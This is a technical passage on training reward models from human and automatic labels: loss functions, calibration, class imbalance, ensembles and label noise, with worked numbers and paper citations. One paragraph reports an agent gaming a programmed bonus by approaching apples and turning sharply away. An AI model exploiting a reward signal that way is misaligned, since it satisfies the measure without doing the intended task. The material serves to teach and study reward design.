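The loss is the negative logarithm of whichever probability applies. Gadetsky and colleagues give this as the usual objective for process reward models trained on human labels. For a solution with three steps and correctness probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the four possible findings are:

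| Grader's finding | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 1.715 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | 0.685 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | 1.532 |

The probabilities add up to 1. If the solution had ten more steps, the last row would split into eleven, but the first three would not change. Once the grader has found an error at step 3, the network's predictions for later steps do not affect the loss.

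The loss of 0.685 is also the sum 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.357, the cross-entropies for the three steps with labels "correct", "correct" and "incorrect". First-error likelihood is therefore ordinary step-by-step cross-entropy that stops after the first mistake. This holds even if the steps are dependent, because each $p_t$ is conditional on the steps before it.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same likelihood and presents it as a fix for models that judge each step in isolation. For labels that end at the first error, the two losses are identical as long as the classifier reads the earlier steps. The paper's loss adds a new term, $-\log(1 - \prod_t p_t)$, for solutions with a wrong final answer. In the three-step example, this term adds $-\log 0.784$, or 0.243.

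This term is not part of the likelihood. A first error at step 3 already implies that the solution contains an error, so the term counts the same fact twice. Its product also runs over all the steps, so it depends on steps after the first error, which the likelihood leaves out. With a fourth step at 0.5, the term would drop to 0.114. The term may still help in practice. Choosing among 128 candidate solutions to each MATH problem, the reward model was right 56.6% of the time with one language model, compared with 54.6% for a standard process reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained both on automatic labels, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra term.

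Another convention labels the whole solution so far instead of its latest step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a partial solution counts as wrong from its first error onward. The predicted error probabilities for the example above would then be 0.1, 0.28 and 0.784. These describe the same distribution as before, but 0.28 is the chance of an error somewhere in the first two steps. The chance that step 2 is wrong, given a correct step 1, is 0.2.

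*Let's Verify Step by Step* argues that stopping at the first error avoids the ambiguity of later steps and makes the comparison with outcome supervision cleaner. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

Stopping at the first error also affects the balance of the labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that with a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At a rate of 10% per step, long solutions yield, on average, nine "correct" labels for every "incorrect" one. A model that ignores the text and always predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325 per step, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a network can find mistakes. Real datasets also contain more "correct" labels than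 "incorrect" ones. In PRM800K, graders marked 73% of the steps correct, although only 14% of the solutions ended in a correct answer.

### From class probabilities to a reward

In symbols, the probability-weighted reward that Reddy and colleagues computed for the room is

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c$$

The designer chooses the constants $R_c$ independently of the labels. For the room, the constants for good, unsafe and neutral were +1, −10 and 0, to make the agent avoid the trap. For the car-racing game, where "good" means driving onto a new patch of road and "unsafe" means leaving the road, they were +10, −1 and 0, so that the agent would not drive too cautiously.

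Take a transition with probabilities of 0.20 for good, 0.05 for unsafe and 0.75 for neutral. The two sets of constants give

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-10) + 0.75 \times 0 = -0.30$$

$$0.20 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 0 = +1.95$$

The same classifier repels the agent with the room's constants and attracts it with the racing constants. With the room's constants, the reward turns negative when the chance of "unsafe" exceeds a tenth of the chance of "good", whereas with the racing constants the chance of "unsafe" must exceed ten times the chance of "good". A transition with a 20% chance of being good and an 80% chance of being unsafe would therefore still earn +1.2 with the racing constants.

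Constants this far apart also magnify some of the classifier's mistakes. In the room, lowering the probability of "unsafe" from 0.05 to 0.02 and moving the difference to "neutral" raises the reward from −0.30 to zero. The same shift on the racetrack changes the reward by 0.03. Cross-entropy doesn't contain the constants, so training gives no extra weight to the errors in the probability of "unsafe" that change the reward most.

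Averaging also loses information. In the room, a transition that is certainly neutral gets a reward of 0, and so does one with a 50% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being unsafe. An agent that receives only the average can't prefer the safe transition.

For written reasoning, the designer has to decide how to score a neutral step. If a network gives a step probabilities of 0.5 for positive, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for negative, the step scores 0.9 when neutral counts as positive and 0.5 when it counts as negative. *Let's Verify Step by Step* tried both, and combined the step scores into a solution score either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. The four combinations picked a correct solution for 77.4% to 78.2% of the test problems, so the choice made little difference there. Multiplying the scores with neutral counted as positive did best. This product is the probability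 that no step is wrong, and it is slightly biased against long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.98 give a solution score of 0.82, while thirty such steps give 0.55.

That test ranked only finished solutions to the same problem. A reinforcement-learning agent responds to the size and sign of the reward at every step, so the small differences in the test are no evidence that the constants have little effect in training.

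### What the fit approaches with unlimited labels

Suppose a very large number of people label the same transition, and a fraction $q(c)$ of them choose category $c$. The average cross-entropy splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_c q(c)\log p_\theta(c) = -\sum_c q(c)\log q(c) + \sum_c q(c)\log\frac{q(c)}{p_\theta(c)}$$

The first part depends only on the labellers. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is never negative and equals zero only when $p_\theta(c) = q(c)$ for every category. Training therefore moves the network's predictions toward the labellers' frequencies. If 20% of labellers call a transition good, 5% call it unsafe and 75% call it neutral, the best possible network predicts those percentages. Its average loss on that transition is 0.69, which is the minimum.

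Squared error splits in a similar way:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h - r_\theta)^2\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(h) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[h] - r_\theta\bigr)^2$$

With squared error, the best prediction is the mean label. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian, so regression on the marks +1, 0 and −1 is valid if the designer wants the mean. If the designer replaces "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" with +1, −10 and 0 before a regression, the fit approaches −0.30 for the transition above, the same value as the classifier gives with the room's constants. With the classifier, however, the designer can change the constants later without retraining. If the squared error is weighted, the fit approaches a weighted mean.

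With first-error labels, the fitted probability for each step approaches the fraction of graders who accept it among those who accepted every earlier step. Suppose 1,000 graders check a three-step solution, and 100 of them mark the first error at step 1, 180 at step 2 and 504 at step 3, while 216 find no error. The fitted probabilities approach 900/1000 = 0.9, 720/900 = 0.8 and 216/720 = 0.3. Only the 720 graders who accepted the first two steps label the third. If some graders are more lenient than others, the lenient ones are over-represented among the 720, so the predictions for late steps describe them better than they describe graders in general.

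These limits hold only under several conditions. The network has to be flexible enough to represent the frequencies, and training has to find the minimum. The network also needs the information that the labellers used. If people judge a video and the network receives single frames, it can at best learn the average label over all the videos that contain such a frame. The labellers' habits have to stay the same, or the fit will mix their earlier and later standards. Labels also have to keep accumulating on every kind of transition the model will score, because the loss doesn't directly constrain its predictions elsewhere.

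Choosing which transitions to label does not change the probability the network learns in the limit if the choice comes before the label, as it does in ReQueST. Discarding labels afterwards can change it. Suppose each grader calls a certain step correct with probability 0.8, three graders mark it independently, and the dataset keeps only unanimous verdicts. All three say "correct" with probability 0.512 and "incorrect" with probability 0.008, so the network learns a probability of about 0.98 instead of 0.8.

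Real models do not reach the limit. *Let's Verify Step by Step* reports that its largest reward model, trained on all of PRM800K, was slightly biased towards positive labels. When the researchers used that model to label training data for smaller ones, they counted a step as wrong if its predicted probability of being negative exceeded 20%.

A reward model that fits the labels perfectly predicts the labellers' judgments, which may differ from the true reward. If the trap is hard to see on the screen and nine in ten people overlook it, the predicted probability of "unsafe" converges to 0.10, and more labels from the same people only make that estimate more precise. The mean label matches the true reward if the labellers' errors average out to zero, but the labels alone can't show whether they do. If the assumption about what a label means is false, the model can converge to a different quantity.

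## Fitting the network by gradient descent

A loss function determines which network would be best, but someone still has to find that network with a limited number of labels. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled episodes into training, validation and test sets.
2. Decide what the network receives as input.
3. Take a network pretrained on other data and add a small output layer, called a *head*, for the labels.
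4. Draw a random batch of labelled transitions and take a gradient step.
5. Keep drawing batches until the loss on the validation set stops falling.

The split between training and test data should keep each episode whole, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If frame 57 is in the training set and frame 58 is in the test set, a network can do well on the test by memorizing frame 57. For written reasoning, the split should keep each problem whole. Pisano and Navigli removed every MATH test problem from PRM800K before training, because one of their tests, ProcessBench, uses the same problems.

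Rare events make it harder to split the data into training and test sets. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied ReQueST to a simulated arena where an agent eats apples and must not fall off the edge, using reward sketches from human contractors. A careless split could have put every eaten apple in the training set, so the researchers grouped the frames by situation and split each group separately. But they pooled the frames of all the sketches first, so neighbouring frames could end up in both sets and make the test loss misleadingly low. Grouping whole episodes by whether an apple gets eaten, then splitting each group, would avoid both problems.

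The network's input has to contain whatever the annotator reacted to. When an agent eats an apple, the only visible sign is that the apple disappears from one frame to the next, so a network that receives single images can't recognise the event. When Rahtz and colleagues tried the labels good, unsafe and neutral, they gave the network five frames at a time. Their main model received one frame and predicted closeness to an apple, and the agent got a programmed bonus when that prediction rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

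Reward models built on pretrained features need much less training. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning system in which a person corrects the arm by hand, the reward model is a classifier that recognises a successful insertion. It uses a frozen image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the layers on top are trained, and about 4,500 labelled frames and 100 updates are enough. But if the frozen network gives two pictures the same features, the layers on top can't learn to tell them apart, no matter how many labels are added.

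### One update by hand

Suppose an untrained classifier for the room with the trap gives all three categories the same raw score, or *logit*. Each category then has a probability of 1/3, and the predicted reward is (1 − 10 + 0)/3 = −3.0. The person labels the transition "unsafe". For softmax with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label:

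$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. In the order good, unsafe, neutral, the gradient is (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). A gradient descent step of size 0.5 subtracts half of this gradient from the logits, which changes them from zero to (−0.167, 0.333, −0.167). The probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.333 to 0.452, the loss falls from 1.099 to 0.794, and the predicted reward drops to about −4.2.

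Training can't change the logits of one transition in isolation, because they come from weights that all transitions share. If the last layer computes $z_c = w_c \cdot \phi$ from a list of features $\phi$, the slope for the weights $w_c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,\phi$. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, use the two-category version of this formula. For another transition with features $\phi'$, an update with step size $\eta$ changes the logits by

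$$\Delta z'_c = -\eta\,(p_c - y_c)\,(\phi \cdot \phi')$$

The effect therefore depends on how much the two sets of features overlap. The table shows how the "unsafe" label affects other transitions that also started with equal logits, assuming all feature lists have length 1.

| Overlap $\phi \cdot \phi'$ | Probability of "unsafe" | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same features) | 0.452 | −4.2 |
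| 0.8 | 0.427 | −4.0 |
| 0 | 0.333 | −3.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.280 | −2.4 |

This lets a few hundred labels cover thousands of similar transitions. It also means that a correct label can make a prediction worse, as in the last row, where the transition now looks safer although nobody has judged it. In a full network, every update also changes the earlier layers, so the features change too.

Once the network assigns a label a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's logit is only 0.01 in size, and the example has almost no further effect on training. The slopes are largest for labels to which the network assigns low probability, including wrong labels, which a large network can eventually memorise.

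Most projects use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of a fixed step size. Both adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients.

### Rare classes

If 2% of transitions are good, 27% of random batches of 64 contain no good transition. In the apple experiment, only about 10 of the first 500 trajectories showed an apple being eaten. Practitioners therefore often draw batches with a fixed share of each class. This gives the network a steady signal about the rare class but also changes the class frequencies it learns.

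Let $\pi_c$ be the natural share of class $c$ and $b_c$ its share of the batches. If the batches draw at random within each class, the fitted probability becomes

$$p'_c \propto p_c\,\frac{b_c}{\pi_c}$$

Raising "good" from 2% to 50% multiplies its odds against everything else by (0.50/0.50)/(0.02/0.98) = 49. A transition with a true probability of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, which become 5.44 to 1, so the network scores it at 0.84. Subtracting $\log(b_c/\pi_c)$ from each logit before the softmax corrects this. With two classes, this is equivalent to lowering the logit for "good" by log 49, or 3.89, which brings 0.84 back to 0.10.

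The correction is unnecessary for ranking single transitions, because multiplying all odds by 49 preserves their order. It matters when an agent adds up the scores of several transitions. Suppose good transitions are worth 1 and all others 0, and the agent can choose between 20 transitions that are each good with probability 0.10 and 4 that are each good with probability 0.90. The true expected returns are 2.0 and 3.6. Without the correction, the predicted returns are 16.9 and 4.0, so the agent chooses the 20 transitions even though their true expected return is lower.

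Regression has the same problem, but there is no logit to shift. Rahtz and colleagues drew 40% of each batch from frames sketched as close to an apple, 30% from frames close to a hazard and 30% from the rest. Suppose annotators give a blurry frame 0.8 one time in ten and 0.2 otherwise, for a mean of 0.26. If each example labelled 0.8 is ten times as likely to be drawn as each example labelled 0.2, the fit approaches 0.52. The designer can correct this by multiplying each example's loss by $\pi_c/b_c$, where $\pi_c$ is its group's share of the data and $b_c$ is that group's share of the batches. This restores the original average while still putting rare examples in every batch.

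Neither method adds information. Balanced batches only repeat the same ten examples of eaten apples, and the agent trained on the three labels ate barely one apple per episode. Adding more examples of the rare class helps more than weighting the existing ones.

Li, Huang and colleagues dealt with imbalance by choosing which solutions to train on. Their dataset has 3.17 million automatically labelled reasoning steps about images, of which 3.57% are wrong. They compared training on a random quarter of the solutions with training on a quarter that favoured solutions containing both right and wrong steps, where 11% of the steps were wrong. The mixed quarter produced models that were better at finding errors in a human-labelled test. Another quarter, chosen for the lowest estimated success rates, had even more errors but did worse than the mixed one, probably because many of its "correct" labels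 were unreliable. Tripling the share of errors in the training data should also raise the predicted chance of error, which would matter if someone used the scores as rewards.

### Regularisation and early stopping

*Regularisation* makes the network less likely to fit every detail of the training labels. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units during training (10% in the apple experiment). Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, which pulls the logits towards zero and the probabilities towards each other. For a transition about which the network has learned nothing, this leads to a predicted reward of −3.0 with the room's constants and +3.0 with those of the car-racing game. Weight decay therefore discourages the agent in the room from visiting unfamiliar places but encourages the car-racing agent to visit them.

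A designer can avoid this by exempting the output layer's constant terms from the decay, so that the network predicts the class frequencies by default. With 2% good and 1% unsafe transitions, the default reward becomes −0.08 in the room and +0.19 on the racetrack.

Weight decay can regularise a network less than its published value suggests. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains a process reward model for biology, lists a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.000005. Common implementations of AdamW multiply the two, so over 10,000 updates the decay would shrink a weight by only 0.05%. With these settings, the pretrained starting point and the short training probably do far more than weight decay to prevent overfitting.

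*Early stopping* ends training when the validation loss stops improving. Once a network classifies the training labels correctly, it can lower their cross-entropy further just by enlarging its logits. Suppose the right probabilities for a transition are 0.20 for good, 0.05 for unsafe and 0.75 for neutral. Doubling the logits changes them to 0.066, 0.004 and 0.930. The most probable category is still "neutral", but in the room the predicted reward rises from −0.30 to +0.02, so the agent is slightly rewarded for a transition it should avoid.

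Accuracy on the validation set would not reveal this change, but the average cross-entropy would rise from 0.69 to 0.87. The measure used to decide when to stop training should therefore match what the model will be used for. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) keeps the version of its model that best locates the first error in validation solutions. That is reasonable for finding errors, but it does not ensure that the scores are the right size.

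The safe number of passes over the data depends on the task. Rahtz and colleagues trained on 20,000 batches of 64, or about 50 passes over roughly 25,000 sketched values. By then the validation loss had levelled off. Li, Huang and colleagues saw slight overfitting within four passes over a random quarter of their data, and used a single pass in their remaining experiments.

### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the transitions it scores at 0.8 are good. One common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. Another is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

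Suppose a model scores half of all transitions at 0.9 and the other half at 0.2, and 70% of the first half and 20% of the second are good. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10 and its Brier score is 0.205. A useless model that always predicts 0.45 would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.248, so ECE shouldn't be reported alone.

The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labels. In the example of the doubled logits, $T = 2$ restores the original probabilities and the reward of −0.30. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) notes that temperature scaling never changes which option a model gives the highest probability. With three categories, however, it can change which of two transitions has the higher predicted reward, as the change of sign in the room shows. The paper also points out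 that a shared temperature can't help if the model is overconfident on one source of data and underconfident on another.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two more flexible methods. Platt scaling fits a scale and an offset. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which can follow more complicated distortions but needs more labels. A modest number of labels may be enough when the new data resemble the old. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labels reduced the ECE of a model's step scores from 0.073 to 0.011.

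*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of a leading process reward model with the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The scores were too high, especially for weak language models and difficult problems. On competition problems from AIME, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.24 and 0.51. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression often failed on these problems because they apply the same correction to every score. Retraining the reward model's head on 500 other problems to predict quantiles of the success rate brought the ECE below 0.10 for all six language models.

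Part of this error comes from the difference between a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the reward model's error from the effect of changing the language model. For example, a reward model might score a partial solution 0.9 when the language model used for the labels would finish it correctly 70% of the time and a weaker one 40% of the time. The score is then 0.5 too high for the weaker model, with 0.2 due to the reward model's error and 0.3 due to the switch.

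The exact values of the scores matter when a program uses them to decide how many solutions to sample. A 99% chance of at least one correct solution requires 7 attempts if each succeeds with probability 0.5, but 44 if the probability is 0.1. Park and colleagues tested this kind of rule on MATH problems with a small Llama model. Sampling 64 solutions per problem and choosing the best gave 47.6% correct answers. With the original scores, the rule stopped after about one sample and got 22.8%. With recalibrated scores, it got 46.2% using 64% as many samples as the fixed 64 per problem.

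*The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that a calibration correction fitted before reinforcement learning may also be wrong by the end of it. As the policy improves, it produces different transitions, and the distribution of scores shifts.

### Ensembles from different seeds

A single network gives no sign of how much its prediction depends on chance. For ReQueST, Reddy and colleagues trained four networks on the same labels with different random seeds, which typically set the starting weights and the order of the batches. They averaged the four sets of probabilities to predict the reward. They had no need to give each network a different sample of the data, since changing the seed alone worked well. Their measure of disagreement is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each network's probabilities and the mean:

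$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_i}\,\|\,p_\theta\bigr)$$

Suppose all four networks give one transition in the room a probability of 0.5 for good and 0.5 for unsafe. For a second transition, two networks give 0.9 to good and 0.1 to unsafe, and the other two give the reverse. The mean probabilities are the same, so the predicted reward is −4.5 for both, but the disagreement is 0 for the first transition and 0.37 for the second. We would expect the first pattern if people themselves are divided, so more labels would not change the prediction. In the second, the existing labels don't settle the answer, but a few more could. Disagreement can therefore be used to choose what to label next, or as a reason to lower the reward.

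Disagreement among the networks doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. They all learn from the same wrong labels and lack the same inputs. They may also extrapolate in the same way, as the four networks probably did early in the room experiment, when their average was too high beyond the goal. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's uncertainty is hard to estimate, and their algorithm also looks for transitions far from any labelled one.

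Pretraining probably makes shared mistakes more common. If four classifiers use the same frozen image network, the seed affects only their heads, and none of them can use information that the image network discards. Using a separately pretrained network for each classifier would make them differ more, but this takes a lot of compute for language models with billions of weights.

### Recipes in current use

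Recent process reward models usually start from a language model that can already solve the kind of problem they will grade. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trains the model to predict a label after each step, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* did, and computes the loss only on those labels. Robot projects either train a small classifier for one task, as PAKT does, or adapt a general model that handles images and text. *VLAW* (2026) adapts such a model using 16 frames from each attempt.

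| Source | Starting point | What the model predicts | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DC-W2S* | Qwen3-4B with a new head | A score per step | 3 passes, batches of 256 |
| *Noise-aware Learning* | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Positive or negative, per step | 1 pass per stage |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | InternVL2.5-8B | Yes or no, per step | 1 pass |
| *PAKT* | Frozen ResNet-10 | Success or not, per frame | 100 updates |
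| *VLAW* | Qwen3-VL-4B | Yes or no, per attempt | 200 updates, batches of 128 |

The learning rate in PAKT is 60 times that in DC-W2S. Large steps could destroy the abilities that made a language model a useful starting point, but a new head has no learned abilities to destroy.

Robot projects often convert the probability into a yes-or-no reward with a strict threshold. PAKT gives a reward of 1 if the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so an agent can't accumulate reward from many doubtful frames. VLAW requires a probability above 0.8 for "yes", because the model's plain answers counted too many failures as successes. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, the threshold substantially reduced these errors. The threshold also makes the model more likely to reject real successes, which slows learning.

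The right threshold depends on the class balance. A third of PAKT's training frames show success. If only one frame in 150 does during reinforcement learning, the odds correction turns a score of 0.85 into a probability of about 0.07. This estimate is too pessimistic for PAKT because the researchers deliberately collected failures that look like successes, such as a memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot, and random frames from the robot's work would be easier to reject.

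Such examples also address mistakes that can't be filtered out with any threshold. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that a leading commercial model gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was supposed to put a toy on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. *Robometer* (2026) reports a similar weakness in RoboReward's own model, which often gave the maximum score when the robot moved the wrong object. A policy trained on those scores dropped a piece of toy corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

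General robot reward models also have to combine labels from different sources. *FLORA* (2026) puts them all on a five-point scale, with failure as 1, success as 5 and partial success in between. If most recordings have only a success-or-failure label, the middle scores become another rare class.

Some of this training may be unnecessary. *TOPReward* (2026) derives a success score from the word probabilities of a general image-and-text model, without any reward training. On 279 robot attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 93.9% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model and 96.5% with a 32-billion-parameter one. The figure for Robometer's trained 4-billion-parameter model was 93.0%. It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from model size. The test also measures only the order of the scores, so anyone who wants to add them up as rewards would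 still need labels to calibrate them.

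## Errors in the labels

A label is wrong if the person would have chosen a different one after careful judgement. Training fits wrong labels by the same rule as right ones, so the damage depends largely on where the mistakes fall. A person who means "neutral" and hits the key for "unsafe" has made a random slip, which could have happened on any transition. Other mistakes cluster on certain transitions, because the trap is faint on the screen or a line of algebra is easy to misread. Labellers also differ from one another. One may call every near miss unsafe, while another reserves the word for an actual fall. (Key presses that come late and credit the wrong frame are a further source of error, which Deep TAMER's weights reduce.)

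Random errors distort the learned reward in a way that a designer can calculate and partly correct. Clustered errors are worse, because the network learns them as a pattern. Differences between labellers can have either effect, depending on who labels which recordings. Suppose a strict labeller marks 15% of harmless transitions unsafe and a lenient one marks 5%, and the strict one labels all the recordings from the right half of the room while the lenient one labels those from the left. With the room's value of −10 for unsafe, the learned reward for empty floor is −1.5 per step on the right and −0.5 on the left, so the agent learns to keep left even though empty floor is harmless on both sides. If the designer assigns recordings at random, in equal shares, the learned reward for empty floor is −1.0 per step everywhere.

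### What random slips do to the reward

Take two categories first, "good" and "not good". Let $p$ be the probability that a careful person would call a transition good, and suppose a slip reverses the label with probability $e$, whatever the transition. A "good" label then comes either from a good transition without a slip or from a bad one with a slip, so the network learns

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

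Li, Huang and colleagues use the same formula in their analysis of process reward models. With $e = 0.1$, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9, a probability of 0 becomes 0.1, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Every other prediction moves towards 0.5, but the order of the transitions stays the same as long as $e$ is below 0.5.

The added constant $e$ does the most harm when good transitions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transitions are good, and labelers mislabel 5% of the good ones and 5% of the rest. They mark 19 of the 20 good transitions as good, but also 49 of the other 980. Of the 68 "good" labels, 49 are wrong, or 72%.

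The two kinds of labelling error can have different rates. If people call a bad transition good with probability $a$ and a good one bad with probability $b$, the network learns $(1-a-b)\,p + a$, where $p$ is the probability that the transition is good. Statisticians call $1-a-b$ *Youden's index*. When it is positive, the network still ranks transitions in the right order. When it is zero, the labels carry no information, and when it is negative, the order reverses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports the same boundary in a language model trained by reinforcement learning on Python tasks with an artificially noisy grader. Accuracy rose with training when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

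An intact order is not enough once an agent adds up rewards. In the room, suppose people mark a share $q$ of goal transitions unsafe and make no other mistakes. The predicted reward for the goal approaches

$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times(-10) = 1 - 11q$$

This turns negative when $q$ exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so labellers who recognise the goal nine times out of ten would teach the agent to avoid it. With the car-racing constants (+10 for good and −1 for unsafe), the value is $10 - 11q$, which stays positive until people get 91% of these labels wrong. In the room, mistakes in the other direction have little effect. If people mark 10% of trap transitions as good, the trap is still worth −8.9.

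Now suppose people mark 10% of all safe transitions unsafe and 10% of trap transitions neutral.

| Transition | Labels | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% good, 10% unsafe | −0.1 | +1 |
| Neutral | 90% neutral, 10% unsafe | −1.0 | 0 |
| Trap | 90% unsafe, 10% neutral | −9.0 | −10 |

The goal is still the best place and the trap the worst. If every episode has the same length, the agent still heads for the goal and stays there. But if both the goal and the trap end the episode, the agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode quickly. Without discounting, the total penalty is 9.0 for a trap one step away, 8.1 for a goal behind eight neutral steps, and 9.1 for a goal behind nine. The agent therefore chooses the trap when the goal is behind nine or more neutral steps, and crossing the room takes at least a hundred. Discounting helps because it reduces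 the total penalty for a long walk. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 the agent chooses the trap only from 22 neutral steps onwards, and with $\gamma$ at 0.8 it never does, since even an endless walk has a total penalty of only 5.

### From the common pattern to the memorised mistake

These calculations assume that the network can't fit each label individually, but large networks can. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave photographs random labels, and standard image classifiers still learned to reproduce them perfectly on the training set. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues found that networks trained on partly wrong labels first learn the simple patterns that many examples share. Their accuracy on clean test data rises during this phase, then falls as they memorise the remaining examples.

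The sizes of the gradients explain why a network learns the pattern shared by similar transitions before it memorises wrong labels. Suppose 100 transitions look almost alike, and people label 90 of them correctly as good and 10 wrongly as not good. A simple classifier has one shared weight for what the transitions have in common and one private weight for the quirks of each. All predictions start at 0.5, so each label contributes a gradient of size 0.5. On the shared weight, 90 of these gradients point one way and 10 the other, leaving a net gradient of 40, which is 80 times the gradient on any private weight. The classifier therefore learns the shared pattern first. When the prediction reaches 0.9, the gradients on the shared weight cancel, because 90 × 0.1 equals 10 × 0.9. But the gradient on each private weight is still 0.9 if the label is wrong, compared with 0.1 if it is right. From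 then on, the private weights of the mislabelled transitions change the most, as the classifier memorises the mistakes.

In this simple classifier, memorisation would damage only the predictions for the ten mislabelled transitions. The prediction for new transitions would rise from 0.9 towards 1, because the memorised labels would stop lowering it. Real networks have few features that belong to a single transition, so a memorised mistake also changes the predictions for similar transitions. This matters particularly for video, where the frames just before and after a mislabelled frame are nearly identical to it.

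Early stopping works well against random slips, even if the validation labels also contain some. Memorising the slips in the training set doesn't help the network predict those in the validation set, so the validation loss rises. Early stopping doesn't protect against clustered mistakes. If people mark every dimly lit goal transition unsafe, the network learns this common pattern early, and doing so lowers the validation loss because the validation labels contain the same mistake.

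More recent evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models on mathematics and science tolerated up to 70% wrong answers, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. The combinations of model and subject that learned fastest from clean answers tended to tolerate fewer wrong ones. Llama fitted the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, which the paper takes as a sign of memorisation, so fast progress on the training set isn't evidence that the labels are correct. These models learned from reference answers rather than step labels, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to reward models.

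Reports that training tolerates many wrong labels also depend on those labels actually being wrong. Earlier work found that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those "incorrect" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers differed from the reference only in format. After Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data and trained again, the model was 9% less accurate on a set of MATH problems than one trained on clean data, and it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With 10% wrong answers, accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data.

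### Step labels from sampled continuations

Many process reward models learn from automatically generated labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A language model called the *completer* takes the solution up to that step and finishes it $N$ times, and a program compares the answers with the known one. The *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation is correct and 0 otherwise. The *soft* label is the fraction that are correct. With a 7-billion-parameter completer and eight continuations per step, this method labelled about 440,000 solutions.

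To check label quality, Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with four continuations agreed with 86% of the hand labels. The training set's labels were probably less accurate, because they came from a much smaller completer and also covered the harder MATH problems. The 70-billion-parameter completer had also trained on the questions it was completing. When Wang and colleagues removed those questions from its training data, its labels got markedly worse.

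More continuations made the hard labels less accurate because they gave a wrong step more chances to be labeled "correct". If a single continuation succeeds with probability $r$, a step with $N$ continuations gets that label with probability $1-(1-r)^N$.

| Success rate $r$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

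A success rate of 0.05 could mean a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs, or a correct step in a problem the completer can hardly solve. Raising the number of continuations, $N$, means fewer correct steps are labelled wrong, but more of the repaired errors are labelled correct. No value of $N$ fixes both problems, because the method estimates whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. Soft labels have the same flaw, although they discard less information.

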